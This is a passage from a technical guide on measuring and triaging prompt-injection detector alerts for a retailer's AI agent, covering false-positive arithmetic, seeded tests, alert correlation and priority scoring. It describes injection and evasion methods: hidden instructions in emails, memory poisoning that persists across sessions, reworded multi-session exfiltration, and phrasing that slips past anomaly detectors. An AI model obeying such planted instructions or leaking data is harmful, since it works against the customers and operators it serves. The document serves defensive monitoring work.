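That precision depends heavily on the test having 4.5 attacks for every harmless prompt. The system flagged 11% of the harmless prompts, but with only 200 of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 16%. Alshammari and Alsaleh say they made the test attack-heavy on purpose and warn against treating it as production traffic. They also note that the harmless prompts were few and came from a single source.

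Test sets for detectors often contain a large share of attacks. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) compared three open-source detectors on 11,000 malicious prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

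Alshammari and Alsaleh also report that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46% with the keyword filter alone to 19% with the full system. They say they judged success from the model's responses, but in all three set-ups this share equals the share of attacks that the system missed, so it gives no information beyond the recall.

### The same detector at the retailer

We assume that one in a thousand of the retailer's 100,000 daily runs contains an injection, which gives 100 malicious runs and 99,900 harmless ones. The table applies the published rates to these numbers. For the middle set-up, 567 caught attacks at a precision of 0.976 imply about 14 false positives, from which we calculated the false positive rate.

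| Set-up | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 54% | 3% | 98.8% | 54 | 2,997 | 1.8% |
| With the four rules | 63% | 7% | 97.6% | 63 | 6,993 | 0.9% |
| With the anomaly detector | 81% | 11% | 97.1% | 81 | 10,989 | 0.7% |

Reviewing the full system's alerts at five minutes each would take about 920 hours a day, or 115 people working eight-hour shifts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 security alerts a day from all sources. This detector alone would produce more than three times as many.

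In the test, the full system caught 243 attacks that the keyword filter missed, and the anomaly detector accounts for 162 of them. At the retailer, the detector would add 18 true alerts a day and about 4,000 false ones, so an analyst would have to dismiss about 222 false alerts to find each extra attack.

These figures are rough, since the confidence interval alone runs from about 7,000 to 16,000 false alerts a day. The base rate is even less certain. If one run in a hundred were malicious, precision would rise to 6.9%, and at one in ten thousand it would fall to 0.07%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates for this reason. The number of false alerts would hardly change over this range, so the retailer can plan its staffing without knowing the base rate.

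For half of its alerts to be right, the retailer would need true and false alerts to be equal:

$$F = \frac{\pi R}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.81}{0.999} \approx 0.0008$$

This is a false positive rate of about 0.08%, more than a hundred times lower than the measured 11%. It would produce 162 alerts a day, requiring 13.5 hours of review, which two people could manage. A single detector is unlikely to reach this rate without missing many attacks, so operators usually need further evidence before they ask a person to review an alert.

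Alshammari and Alsaleh are much more optimistic about workload, but their arithmetic is wrong. They say that 10,000 queries a day at a false positive rate of 0.110 would generate about 110 false alerts a month. The correct figure is about 1,100 a day, or 33,000 a month. At their own estimate of 15 minutes each, review would take 8,250 hours a month instead of 27.5. Their claim that the costs and benefits strongly favour deployment rests on the 27.5-hour figure. They also compare a month of review with 162 extra detections that came from a test with 900 attacks, not from a month of traffic.

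A published false positive rate often applies to one piece of text, but an agent may read many in a run. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tool results and a run has ten of them, the chance of at least one false flag is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, assuming independent errors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, therefore also reports the share of clean tasks in which a detector flagged at least one tool result. An operator should convert the vendor's figure to a per-run rate before using it in the formula.

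The retailer could also check fewer runs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate. Suppose 5,000 of the retailer's runs each day try to issue a refund or write to a new address, and these include 60 of the 100 malicious ones. With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would raise about 49 true alerts and 543 false ones, and precision would rise from 0.7% to about 8%. The retailer would no longer check the other 40 malicious runs, which it may accept if those runs didn't try to do anything harmful.

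### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A detector's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless text it reads, although the formula treats the rate as fixed. The logistic regression behind Abbasi and colleagues' figure of 7.6% flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs built to resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all built to resemble attacks. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless runs used to calculate it.

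Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained two small language models as injection detectors, and both scored above 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. If one prompt in 1,000 were an injection, only 7.0% of the better detector's alerts would be real injections, and 3.8% of the other's. Shire and Kim also tested both detectors on 872 harmless prompts about security-related topics from public collections. The better detector flagged 31% of them and the other flagged 46%. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so these rates don't predict what a typical operator would see.

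In that set, however, they found that the better detector flagged 59% of the prompts containing instruction-like phrases, such as "act as a", and 25% of the rest. The retailer's customers write to ask the agent to do things, so their emails may cause more false alarms than the general instructions in Stanford Alpaca did.

Raising the threshold would help less than one might expect, because in one training run of the better detector that Shire and Kim examined, 32% of the difficult harmless prompts scored at least 0.9. When they added 419 harmless look-alikes to the training data, the false alarm rate on similar hand-made prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts was still 31%. Any harmless examples the retailer uses for training or testing should therefore come from its own mail.

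Larger models don't remove the problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs from one set of test tasks and 31.3% from another. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on the first set and 5.4% on the second. The retailer can't use either figure to predict what to expect on its own traffic.

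### Alerts from AI tools in real SOCs

Large-scale field data on injection alerts is hard to find. The nearest figures come from *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), which the security company Intezer published in August 2026. Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million SOC alerts from Intezer's customers, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as security risks and 0.02% as real attacks.

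These alerts were set off by the use of AI tools and are not detections of prompt injection. Many came from programming agents doing legitimate work on developers' machines. The 0.02% amounts to about 15 alerts, and Fishbein found no confirmed attack carried out by an organisation's own agent. The genuine attacks were mostly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. So the 0.02% is not the precision of an injection detector, and the retailer can't use it as a base rate. The data also doesn't cover injections that raised no alert.

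It does show how existing detection rules perform once customers start using agents. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. For the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of alerts came from harmless activity. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts given a "critical" verdict, after a developer's agent used an ordinary Windows program to set up its working environment. The retailer should therefore count false alerts separately for each rule, because fixing one rule may remove a large part of the queue.

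AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, so a team that plans for the current volume will soon be short of people. Intezer's system sent only 5.4% of these alerts to a human analyst, an approach that requires trusting the automated first review.

### Measuring missed attacks

False alarms appear in the alert queue, but to find missed attacks, someone has to check runs that the detector passed, and almost all of those are harmless.

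In the retailer's case, the full system leaves 88,930 runs unflagged each day, 19 of which contain an injection. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 0.6 missed injections on average and would have a 53% chance of containing none. Reading the sample would take 250 hours at five minutes a run. To expect ten missed injections, the retailer would have to read about 47,000 runs.

If the reviewer finds no injections in a sample of $n$ runs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs, that upper limit is 0.1%, or 89 missed injections a day. With 81 true alerts, recall could be anywhere from 48% to nearly 100%, even if the reviewer recognises every injection in the sample.

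The retailer can get more from the same review effort by sampling risky runs more heavily. Suppose 4,000 unflagged runs issued a refund. The retailer could review 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the remaining 84,930. Each miss found among the refunds would then represent four in the full traffic, and each miss found among the others would represent about 85. The estimate would be biased without these weights. Even with them, a single miss that happened to fall in the second sample would change the estimate a great deal.

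Part of the sample should come from runs with low scores, not just from runs slightly below the threshold, where mistakes seem most likely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies attacks that detectors rate as unlikely to be attacks, and a sample taken only near the threshold would contain none of them. Alshammari and Alsaleh also reviewed 30 of their missed attacks and found that some were phrased like legitimate technical questions. Others told the model to answer with minimal punctuation, which lowered the entropy of a typical harmful response from 4.8 bits to 2.1 and made it look normal to the anomaly detector.

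Because sampling finds so few misses, the retailer also needs seeded tests, in which it plants injections and counts how many the detector flags. If the detector flags 162 of 200 planted injections, its estimated recall is 81%, with a 95% interval from about 75% to 86%. This estimate is far more precise than one from any sample of live traffic the retailer could realistically review. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers planted.

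The test attacks should look like real ones. *Confidently Wrong* argues that a test of indirect injection has to embed the instruction in a host document, since scoring the bare instruction measures something else. The retailer should therefore hide instructions in real complaints about late parcels, with customers' details removed. The tests should use dummy accounts so that a successful attack can't issue a real refund. The audit log should label the runs as tests, in a field that neither the detector nor the analyst can see during the review. The retailer should leave these runs out when it estimates the base rate.

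*Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) describes a Microsoft code notebook that safely simulates a jailbreak, a phishing link and a suspicious client program to check that the right alerts appear. Swift compares it to the EICAR test, a harmless file that antivirus products flag on purpose. Like the retailer's hourly test injection, the notebook confirms that alerting works, but it doesn't measure recall, because a detector that recognises one standard attack may miss every variation on it.

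Analysts can also miss an attack after the detector has flagged it. According to Fuchs, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. If the retailer's analysts opened a random half of their alerts and recognised 90% of the real attacks among them, the whole process would catch $0.81 \times 0.5 \times 0.9$, or 36%, of the injections. Ranking alerts helps only if it puts the right ones first. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you*, based on more than 25 million alerts, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. The retailer should track its planted attacks through to the analyst's decision.

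Real missed attacks will sometimes be discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint or an audit of refunds. For each one, the team should find out whether the detector scanned the text and what score it gave, then add a version of the attack to the seeded tests. These cases are too few and too unusual to estimate recall, but they add attacks that the testers didn't invent.

### Trial operation without blocking

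A new detector should begin in shadow mode, where it records flags on live traffic but blocks nothing. If the retailer turned on blocking with a false positive rate of 11%, about 11,000 harmless customer emails a day would go unanswered. The existing limits on what the agent can do should stay in place during the trial, because the traffic will include real attacks.

The trial gives the retailer a good estimate of the false positive rate with little labelling. When attacks are rare, nearly every flag is false, so the share of runs that the detector flags almost equals the false positive rate. In the example, the detector would flag 11.07% of all runs, and its false positive rate is 11%. A single day of 100,000 runs measures the false positive rate far better than 200 test prompts. It won't reveal the base rate, though, because the gap of 0.07 percentage points between the two rates is smaller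 than ordinary day-to-day variation.

A small test can't confirm the low rate the retailer needs. Even if Alshammari and Alsaleh's system had flagged none of the 200 harmless prompts, its actual false positive rate could still have been 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.08%, the retailer would need about 3,700 harmless runs with no false flags.

The retailer can also use the trial to choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than its team can review. If two analysts can review 160 alerts a day, it can set the threshold at the score that only 160 runs a day exceed. It should then repeat the seeded tests at that threshold, because a higher threshold will miss more attacks. It should also check the alert rate on a later week of traffic, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* picks its thresholds from the same harmless examples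 it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

Alshammari and Alsaleh suggest an eight-week schedule. In the first week the gateway only records traffic, and in the next two the team tunes the rules. Blocking begins in week four, but only for high-confidence rule matches. In weeks five and six the team trains the anomaly detector on the harmless traffic it has collected and lets the detector raise alerts. In the last two weeks the detector blocks a growing share of what it flags.

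The order is sensible, but the retailer should move on when the measurements are good enough rather than because a week has passed. It should also check the traffic it trains the detector on. At the assumed base rate, 1,200 unreviewed runs would contain about one injection, which would do little harm to the training. But an attacker who sent the same message every day during the trial might teach the detector that the message is normal.

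The paper predicts that tuning will reduce the false positive rate to between 5% and 7% within 30 days, but reports no test of this. Even a 5% rate would give the retailer about 5,000 false alerts a day. The paper's maintenance advice is worse for a business of this size. It treats a rate that stays below 5% as a sign that the system may be suppressing too much, but the retailer needs a rate about 60 times lower than that.

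### Measuring again after a change

A threshold that works today can fail after the agent changes, even if the detector stays the same. Alshammari and Alsaleh's anomaly detector relies on response times, refusals and the entropy of the model's answers, all of which may change with a new model or system prompt. They advise operators to recalibrate when they switch models and not to expect the published thresholds to carry over. They also recommend comparing refusal rates, token counts and response times with past values every month, and considering retraining if a difference of more than 10% persists.

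New tools can reduce a detector's accuracy even more. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools from their detectors to simulate an agent with new tools. As the share of familiar tools fell from 100% to zero, the false positive rate of one detector rose from 19% to 66%, and that of another from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the second detector's rate between 5% and 7% throughout. If the retailer gives its agent a tool for issuing discount codes, it should expect the alert rate to change and measure it before release.

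Retraining the detector counts as a change too. When Shire and Kim trained the same model five times with different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the overall results were similar. A team that kept its threshold of 0.80 after a routine retraining could end up with a very different detector. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco keeps each version of its detectors unchanged after release, runs new versions in shadow mode and can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. When two versions process the same traffic, reviewers can concentrate on the runs where the versions' results differ, because both make the same errors on the rest.

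Some changes come without notice, such as when a provider updates a model but keeps its name, so the retailer should run its seeded tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes. It should keep one set of attacks fixed, so that results are comparable over time, and update a second set with new techniques.

Adjusting the threshold after a change until the number of alerts returns to normal requires no labelled examples, but it can leave a detector missing most attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on agents with unfamiliar tools, using 200 unlabelled runs to set each new threshold. One detector's false positive rate fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%, but the other's recall dropped to between 12% and 27%, meaning it missed at least seven in ten attacks. A SOC monitoring only the length of its queue would not have noticed this drop in recall.

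## Combining signals and grouping related alerts

An alert from the retailer's detector has only a 0.7% chance of being a real injection, but other evidence from the same run can raise that chance greatly. Grouping alerts saves work because many share a cause.

### How a second signal changes a weak alert

Suppose the agent reads a flagged email and then tries to send mail to an outside address it has never used. Assume this happens in half of the runs with a real injection and in 0.1% of harmless runs. The behaviour is then 500 times as common after an injection, which is a likelihood ratio of 500.

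The easiest way to combine this with the flag is to use odds, the number of true alerts divided by the number of false ones. The detector raises 81 true alerts a day and 10,989 false ones. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{81}{10{,}989} \times \frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 3.7$$

Odds of 3.7 to 1 mean a probability of about 79%. Counting alerts gives the same answer, since about 40 of the true alerts and 11 of the false ones would include the outside mail. One analyst could review all 51 in just over four hours. The other 40 or so injections, which may have tried something else, would remain among 11,000 alerts that each have a 0.4% chance of being real.

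Both rates are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to the second. If 1% of harmless runs sent mail to a new address, the ratio would be 50 and the probability 27%.

The calculation also assumes that falsely flagged runs are no more likely than other harmless runs to mail a new address, but at the retailer they probably are. For example, a request to send an invoice to a customer's accountant may trigger a false flag and also leads to mail to a new address. About 100 harmless runs a day mail a new address. If the detector flagged 80 of them instead of the expected 11, the probability would be 34%, not 79%. The retailer should therefore measure how often harmless runs mail a new address among those the detector flagged, not among all harmless runs.

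In the extreme case where two similar classifiers make exactly the same mistakes, a flag from the second adds no information to a flag from the first. If each flags 81% of injections and 11% of harmless runs, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 7.4. When the probability of an injection is 0.7% after the first flag, a second flag would raise it to 5% if the classifiers made their mistakes independently, but leaves it at 0.7% if they make the same ones.

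### Sequences worth correlating

Untrusted content may be followed by an unusual tool call, such as one that sends mail to a new address or issues a very large refund. The order matters because content that arrived after the call can't have caused it.

Sensitive data followed by an outbound message is another sequence to look for. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a rule that the monitoring company Datadog uses on its own agents. The rule triggers when the same session contains a prompt flagged for attempted data theft and a tool result with sensitive data. The team limited it to credentials and certain personal information because ordinary email addresses often appear in routine work. Levine and colleagues note that even this combination doesn't prove that data left the company. An investigator would need another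 event to show that, such as a request that sent the data to an unauthorised destination. The retailer's version of the rule would also have to compare the recipient with the address on the order to avoid constant alerts.

Elastic publishes a rule for repeated refusals, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, which covers models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Every ten minutes, it searches the past hour for users with more than one guardrail violation on the same model and cloud account. Someone who tries one forbidden prompt on each of two models won't trigger it. The searches overlap, so several can return the same violations, and the SIEM has to identify the repeats.

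The hardest sequence to catch is a write to the agent's memory followed by odd behaviour in a later run. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested this on five memory systems by adding one malicious instruction to a tool result in an agent's first session, then giving the agent ordinary tasks. In four of the systems, the instruction reached memory about 98% of the time or more, but agents obeyed it in that first session only 21% to 25% of the time. They obeyed it in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and in 9% to 46% when the wording was tuned to each system. The run in which the instruction enters memory will therefore often look normal, and the first visible sign may come much later.

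### Join keys and time windows

To connect two events, the SIEM needs a join key, a value that appears in both records.

| Join key | What it connects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Flagged text and the tool calls that followed | The agent stores an instruction and acts on it in another run |
| Session | Repeated attempts in one conversation | The attacker starts a new conversation |
| User | One person's attempts across sessions | In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim |
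| Agent | Odd behaviour across an agent's runs | A busy agent connects thousands of unrelated runs |
| Document hash | Every run that read the same text | Changing one character changes the hash |
| Destination | Different texts that send data to the same place | The attacker uses a new address each time |

A run's records may come from several systems, so Soto recommends attaching a common trace or transaction identifier to every record. The retailer's mail service would also need to record the identifier. Otherwise, analysts would have to match messages to runs by time.

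Grouping alerts by session key does not link the stages of an attack that uses memory to cross sessions. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes a test in which an agent stores a malicious instruction in the first of four sessions and acts on it in the fourth. Each session has its own identifier and starts without the earlier conversation, so only the stored memory connects the first session to the fourth. Commercial assistants are exposed to similar attacks. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about a user, which they could use after that content was gone.

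The memory entry can serve as a join key if the log records which run wrote it and which runs retrieved it. However, this join misses sessions that retrieve only later copies of the instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned wording, these made up as much as 18% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction. The log should therefore also record which entries the agent had retrieved when it wrote a new one.

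A short time window excludes many coincidences but misses slow attacks. In about 15% of tasks, agents using the Letta memory system still followed an instruction planted more than 30 sessions earlier. This depended on what else was in memory. Letta agents that started with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation never followed the instruction in later tasks.

Long windows, by contrast, pick up too many false positives. With a false positive rate of 11%, a business customer who sends twenty harmless emails in a month has about a 90% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. A rule that required any flag in the past month, followed by mail to a new address, would do little to separate attackers from regular customers.

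Giving a language model a longer history to read may not help either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes an attack spread over six sessions. The attacker poses as an engineer and has an agent read a configuration file, summarise it, encode the summary and send it to an outside address. Each request looks like ordinary work. Azarafrooz compared a model that judged each session alone with one that read the full log at once. Both lost about half their recall when another model reworded the suspicious sessions to look harmless, even though the full log fitted easily within the model's length limit. Keeping only the 50 most suspicious fragments worked better, and recall held up after the rewording. The test is too small to be conclusive, because each set had only 26 attacks and the models all came from one family.

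The retailer can choose a different time window for each sequence. It can match flagged text with tool calls inside a single run, and count refusals over an hour or a day. It shouldn't use a time limit for memory. When a run retrieves an entry and then does something odd, the software can look up the run that wrote the entry, however old the entry is.

### One case for one cause

Suppose someone adds an instruction to the retailer's help page on returns, and the agent reads the page in 500 runs. If the detector flags all 500 runs, analysts could spend 42 hours reaching the same conclusion 500 times. The SIEM should open one case for the page and list the affected runs. It should find those runs by searching for every run that read that version of the page, including any the detector missed.

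The list should keep the action status of each run. If the agent ignored the instruction 497 times and obeyed it three times, a single line reading "500 similar alerts" would hide those three. If the agent obeys the instruction in another run after an analyst has looked at the case, the SIEM should notify the analyst again.

Conventional security teams also group many of their alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) studied 1,202,868 alerts from six months at the security company Sophos. Analysts had grouped 161,886 of them into 30,194 investigations, an average of about five alerts each. Software had already removed duplicates, but the number of alerts still jumped on some days, often because deduplication had failed or someone had misconfigured a rule.

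A simple grouping rule for the retailer would put two alerts in the same case if they occurred within seven days of each other and shared any of the following:

- the hash of the flagged passage
- the sender of the email
- the outside address to which the agent tried to send something

Hashing the passage instead of the whole email lets the rule match copies with different greetings. The rule would correctly handle both the help page and an attacker who sends the same hidden text from many accounts.

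It would also merge unrelated attacks. Two strangers might copy the same injection from a public website, and an analyst who dealt with one sender could close the case while the other was still active. Matches can also form chains. If alert A shares a passage with B, and B shares an address with C, all three end up in one case even though A and C have nothing in common.

Microsoft says Defender may merge incidents when the same user or device triggers several alerts within a set period. That makes sense for an employee's laptop, but the retailer's agent serves every customer through one account. If Defender treated that account as the user, it could merge every attack on the agent into one incident. The retailer should leave very common values, such as this account, out of its grouping rule.

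The rule splits a campaign when an attacker changes everything at once, so forty reworded emails from forty senders, each naming a new address, would become forty cases. The timing of reviews can also split a campaign. Microsoft notes that Defender won't merge two incidents if one is already closed, so an attacker who returns after the review may appear to be a new attacker.

Matching prompts by meaning can link some reworded versions of the same attack. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) converts a prompt's meaning into a string of bits, flips some at random to protect privacy, and compares two prompts by counting the bits that differ. In the paper's tests, both BinaryShield and SimHash, an older way of fingerprinting text, were nearly perfect when only a few words changed. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield's F1 was 0.94 and SimHash's was 0.77.

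However, the test contained equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs, so BinaryShield's precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 on paraphrases imply that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, each of the retailer's 11,000 daily alerts would match roughly 900 others by mistake. A stricter threshold would reduce these false matches but miss more paraphrases.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tried to link attacks on separate agents by comparing sequences of tool calls and writing style. On synthetic data, their method scored a pair of sessions from the same campaign above a pair from different campaigns 82% of the time. Comparing the scores of ordinary injection detectors did so only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the method's success came from writing style, and the 82% figure fell to 60% when sessions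 from the same attacker differed in style and those from different attackers shared one.

Sorting all the sessions into groups worked much less well, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because harmless work also forms clusters. Park and colleagues recommend using the method to suggest related sessions to analysts, not to take action automatically. The retailer could likewise show analysts any matches on meaning or style as suggestions, and merge alerts automatically only when they share an exact value. Analysts will still need a way to split and join cases by hand.

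### Accumulating risk

Some signals are too weak for an alert but become worth investigating when they keep coming from the same source. In Splunk's risk-based alerting, such events go into a separate index, and analysts get a single alert only when the events meet set criteria. One Splunk search for possible prompt injection looks for long-running requests to Ollama, a program for running models locally, and adds 20 points to the source's risk score. Heavy legitimate work also causes long-running requests, so adding points is more sensible than raising an alert. Splunk's *Cisco AI Defense Security Alerts by Application Name* likewise produces risk events instead of sending findings straight to analysts.

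The retailer should assign points to the user for direct attacks and to the source, such as the sender or document, for indirect attacks. Otherwise, a victim who receives many malicious emails would build up a high score. A score for the agent can reveal a poisoned memory or a faulty update, but the retailer would have to compare it with the agent's usual score, because a busy agent will always collect points.

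The method for combining scores matters as well. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why averaging them over a conversation fails. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 however long the attack continues, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll proposes this formula instead:

$$\text{score} = \text{highest message score} + 0.45 \times \frac{\text{suspicious messages}}{\text{all messages}} + 0.15 \times (\text{attack categories} - 1)$$

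The formula adds bonuses for scores that keep rising and for near-identical messages, and caps the total at 1. Four messages scoring 0.5 in one category now reach 0.95. If only the last of four messages is suspicious and scores 0.3, the total is 0.41.

In a test on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones, the method had a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. Nearly all the attacks were artificial conversations assembled from known injection phrases. The method detected no attacks in two other collections, in which attackers used innocuous language. An attacker can also dilute the score with harmless messages, because the formula uses the share of suspicious messages rather than the number. If two messages in every five score 0.5, the total is 0.68 and the conversation passes, however long it lasts.

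Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested scores that build up over time, using a simulated company network and conventional attacks. Each new signal of weight $w$ changes an entity's risk $r$ to

$$1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

and the risk halves every six hours. Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise the risk to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If they come six hours apart, it reaches only 0.625.

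Canale also gave less weight to signals that fire often. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, adding up the signals found 2% of attacks. The formula above found 10%, and discounting common signals raised this to 49%. Passing part of each signal's weight to related entities raised recall from 62% to 81% on attacks that crossed several systems. However, the simulation had unusually complete logs. When Canale removed the table that linked people to their devices, the evidence about one person was split between two scores, and false alarms rose by 64%. On attack types written after the system was tuned, recall was only 30%.

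The retailer would also need to change the discount's settings. Canale divides a signal's score by one plus a tenth of the number of times its rule fires each day. The retailer's check for new addresses would fire about 150 times a day and its classifier about 11,000 times, so the two signals together would produce a risk of only about 0.06, although the likelihood ratio implied a 79% chance that the same pair was a real injection. The retailer should set its weights from its own measured rates and write a separate rule for each combination it already knows to be informative.

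Risk must also decay at a suitable rate. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. A short half-life keeps the queue manageable, but an attacker who sends one email a week will accumulate almost no risk.

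## Setting the priority of an alert

Grouping shortens the retailer's queue, but analysts still have to decide which case to open first. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites research in which large organisations saw up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Starting with every alert marked "Critical" and working down is unreliable, because the severity labels that most security products attach combine the answers to several questions, and each product combines them differently.

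### What a severity label measures

In GitLab's *Security Incident Severity and Priority Matrix*, severity means the actual or potential impact of an incident. Microsoft's *Understand security alerts* bases severity on confidence in the finding and in the malicious intent behind it. Sublime Security's *Rule Severity*, which covers rules for detecting malicious email, describes severity as "confidence-weighted impact". A "high" label can therefore mean that an attack is likely, that it would be damaging, or a combination of the two. A SIEM that sorts alerts from several products by severity label will rank them together even though their labels measure different things.

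Prompt injection adds a complication, because a real injection often has no effect. The retailer needs to estimate three quantities:

- $p$, the chance that the flagged content contains a real injection
- $q$, the chance that a real injection changed an action that took effect, or will do so before anyone intervenes
- $L$, the loss if it does

Priority is their product:

$$\text{priority} = p \times q \times L$$

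This is the average loss to expect from alerts of that kind. The retailer should estimate $q$ as if the injection were real, since $p$ already accounts for the chance that it isn't. Multiplying makes more sense than adding, because an alert needs little attention if any one of the three is close to zero. If the retailer added the numbers, an obvious attack that could cause no loss would end up in the middle of the queue.

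Splunk uses a similar formula with two inputs, impact and confidence. It multiplies them and divides by 100, so a detection with an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70 gets a risk score of 56. The person who writes the detection chooses both numbers in advance, so the score has no separate input for whether a particular attack worked.

The best evidence for $p$ comes from combining signals, such as a flagged email and an attempt to write to a new outside address. A classifier's score is a poor estimate of $p$, because a score of 0.94 doesn't mean a 94% chance of an injection.

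The action status is the main evidence for $q$. If the mail service confirms that a message went to an address found only in the hidden instruction, $q$ is close to 1. If a control blocked the call, $q$ is close to 0 for that run. If the run ended with only normal actions, $q$ is small but not zero, because the agent may have saved the instruction to memory or added an advertisement to an ordinary reply. When the status is unknown, the retailer can use the fraction of injections that the agent followed in seeded tests as a first estimate.

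The loss depends on the agent's tools, the data it could read, whether anyone can undo the action and how many people it affects. The retailer may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't recall an email from a stranger's inbox. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend considering what the model could have reached as well as what it did. This matters most while the action status is unknown, when the retailer should estimate the loss from a bad outcome that the agent's tools would have allowed. It can replace the estimate with the actual loss once the log shows what happened.

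Published guidance suggests checking similar evidence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre asks whether anyone accessed or shared sensitive data, whether the assistant changed records or permissions, and whether the system is down. It also asks whether the incident is ongoing and whether the agent has broad permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adds regulatory exposure, which the retailer could include in $L$ as the likely cost of notifying customers and dealing with a regulator.

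### Four alerts scored

Suppose each point on the loss scale represents £100, so the maximum of 100 means £10,000 or more. All inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Alert | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tries a jailbreak on an assistant without tools, and a filter blocks it | 0.90 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.09 |
| The retailer's agent reads the email with the hidden instruction and sends a message to the outside address | 0.80 | 0.95 | 50 | 38 |
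| The same agent reads a security newsletter that quotes an attack, then behaves normally | 0.05 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.05 |
| A filter stops one agent from reading a poisoned shared document, but 40 other agents can read it | 0.95 | 0.55 | 60 | 31 |

The jailbreak attempt is almost certainly genuine, but the filter stopped it, and the worst the assistant could have done was write something embarrassing.

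The email case uses $p = 0.80$, rounded from the earlier estimate of 79% for that combination of signals. With the more pessimistic estimate of 34%, the priority would be 16.

The newsletter might get the highest classifier score of the four because it contains a known attack word for word. But its author only meant to describe the attack, and the agent did nothing unusual. $p$ still isn't zero, because a model can follow an instruction that the author only meant to quote, and someone could hide a working injection in a newsletter.

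The newsletter and the jailbreak have nearly the same priority for different reasons. The newsletter is probably harmless, but it reached an agent that could do serious damage. The jailbreak was a real attack on an assistant that could do almost none. If a developer gave that assistant a refund tool and $L$ rose from 5 to 50, the same jailbreak would have ten times the priority. Analysts should therefore see the three inputs as well as the result.

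For the shared document, $q$ has to cover the agents that haven't read it yet. If each of the 40 has a 2% chance of obeying the instruction, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

This assumes that the agents behave independently. If they all run the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to obey or ignore the document together. The chance of any loss would then be closer to 2%, but the loss would be much larger, because many agents would leak data at once.

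### Response times and overrides

The retailer could turn these scores into response times like this:

| Priority | Response |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | Page someone, who starts within 15 minutes |
| 10 to 50 | Open a ticket and start within four working hours |
| 1 to 10 | Review by the end of the next working day |
| Below 1 | No individual review; count the alerts by source and check a sample |

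The right cut-offs depend on how many alerts the team can review. If tickets regularly miss the four-hour target, the retailer should raise the cut-offs or hire another reviewer. Otherwise, the team may start to ignore the target.

On score alone, the email and the shared document would both get a ticket, and the other two alerts would get no individual review. The retailer should page someone for the email anyway, which requires override rules. It could use two:

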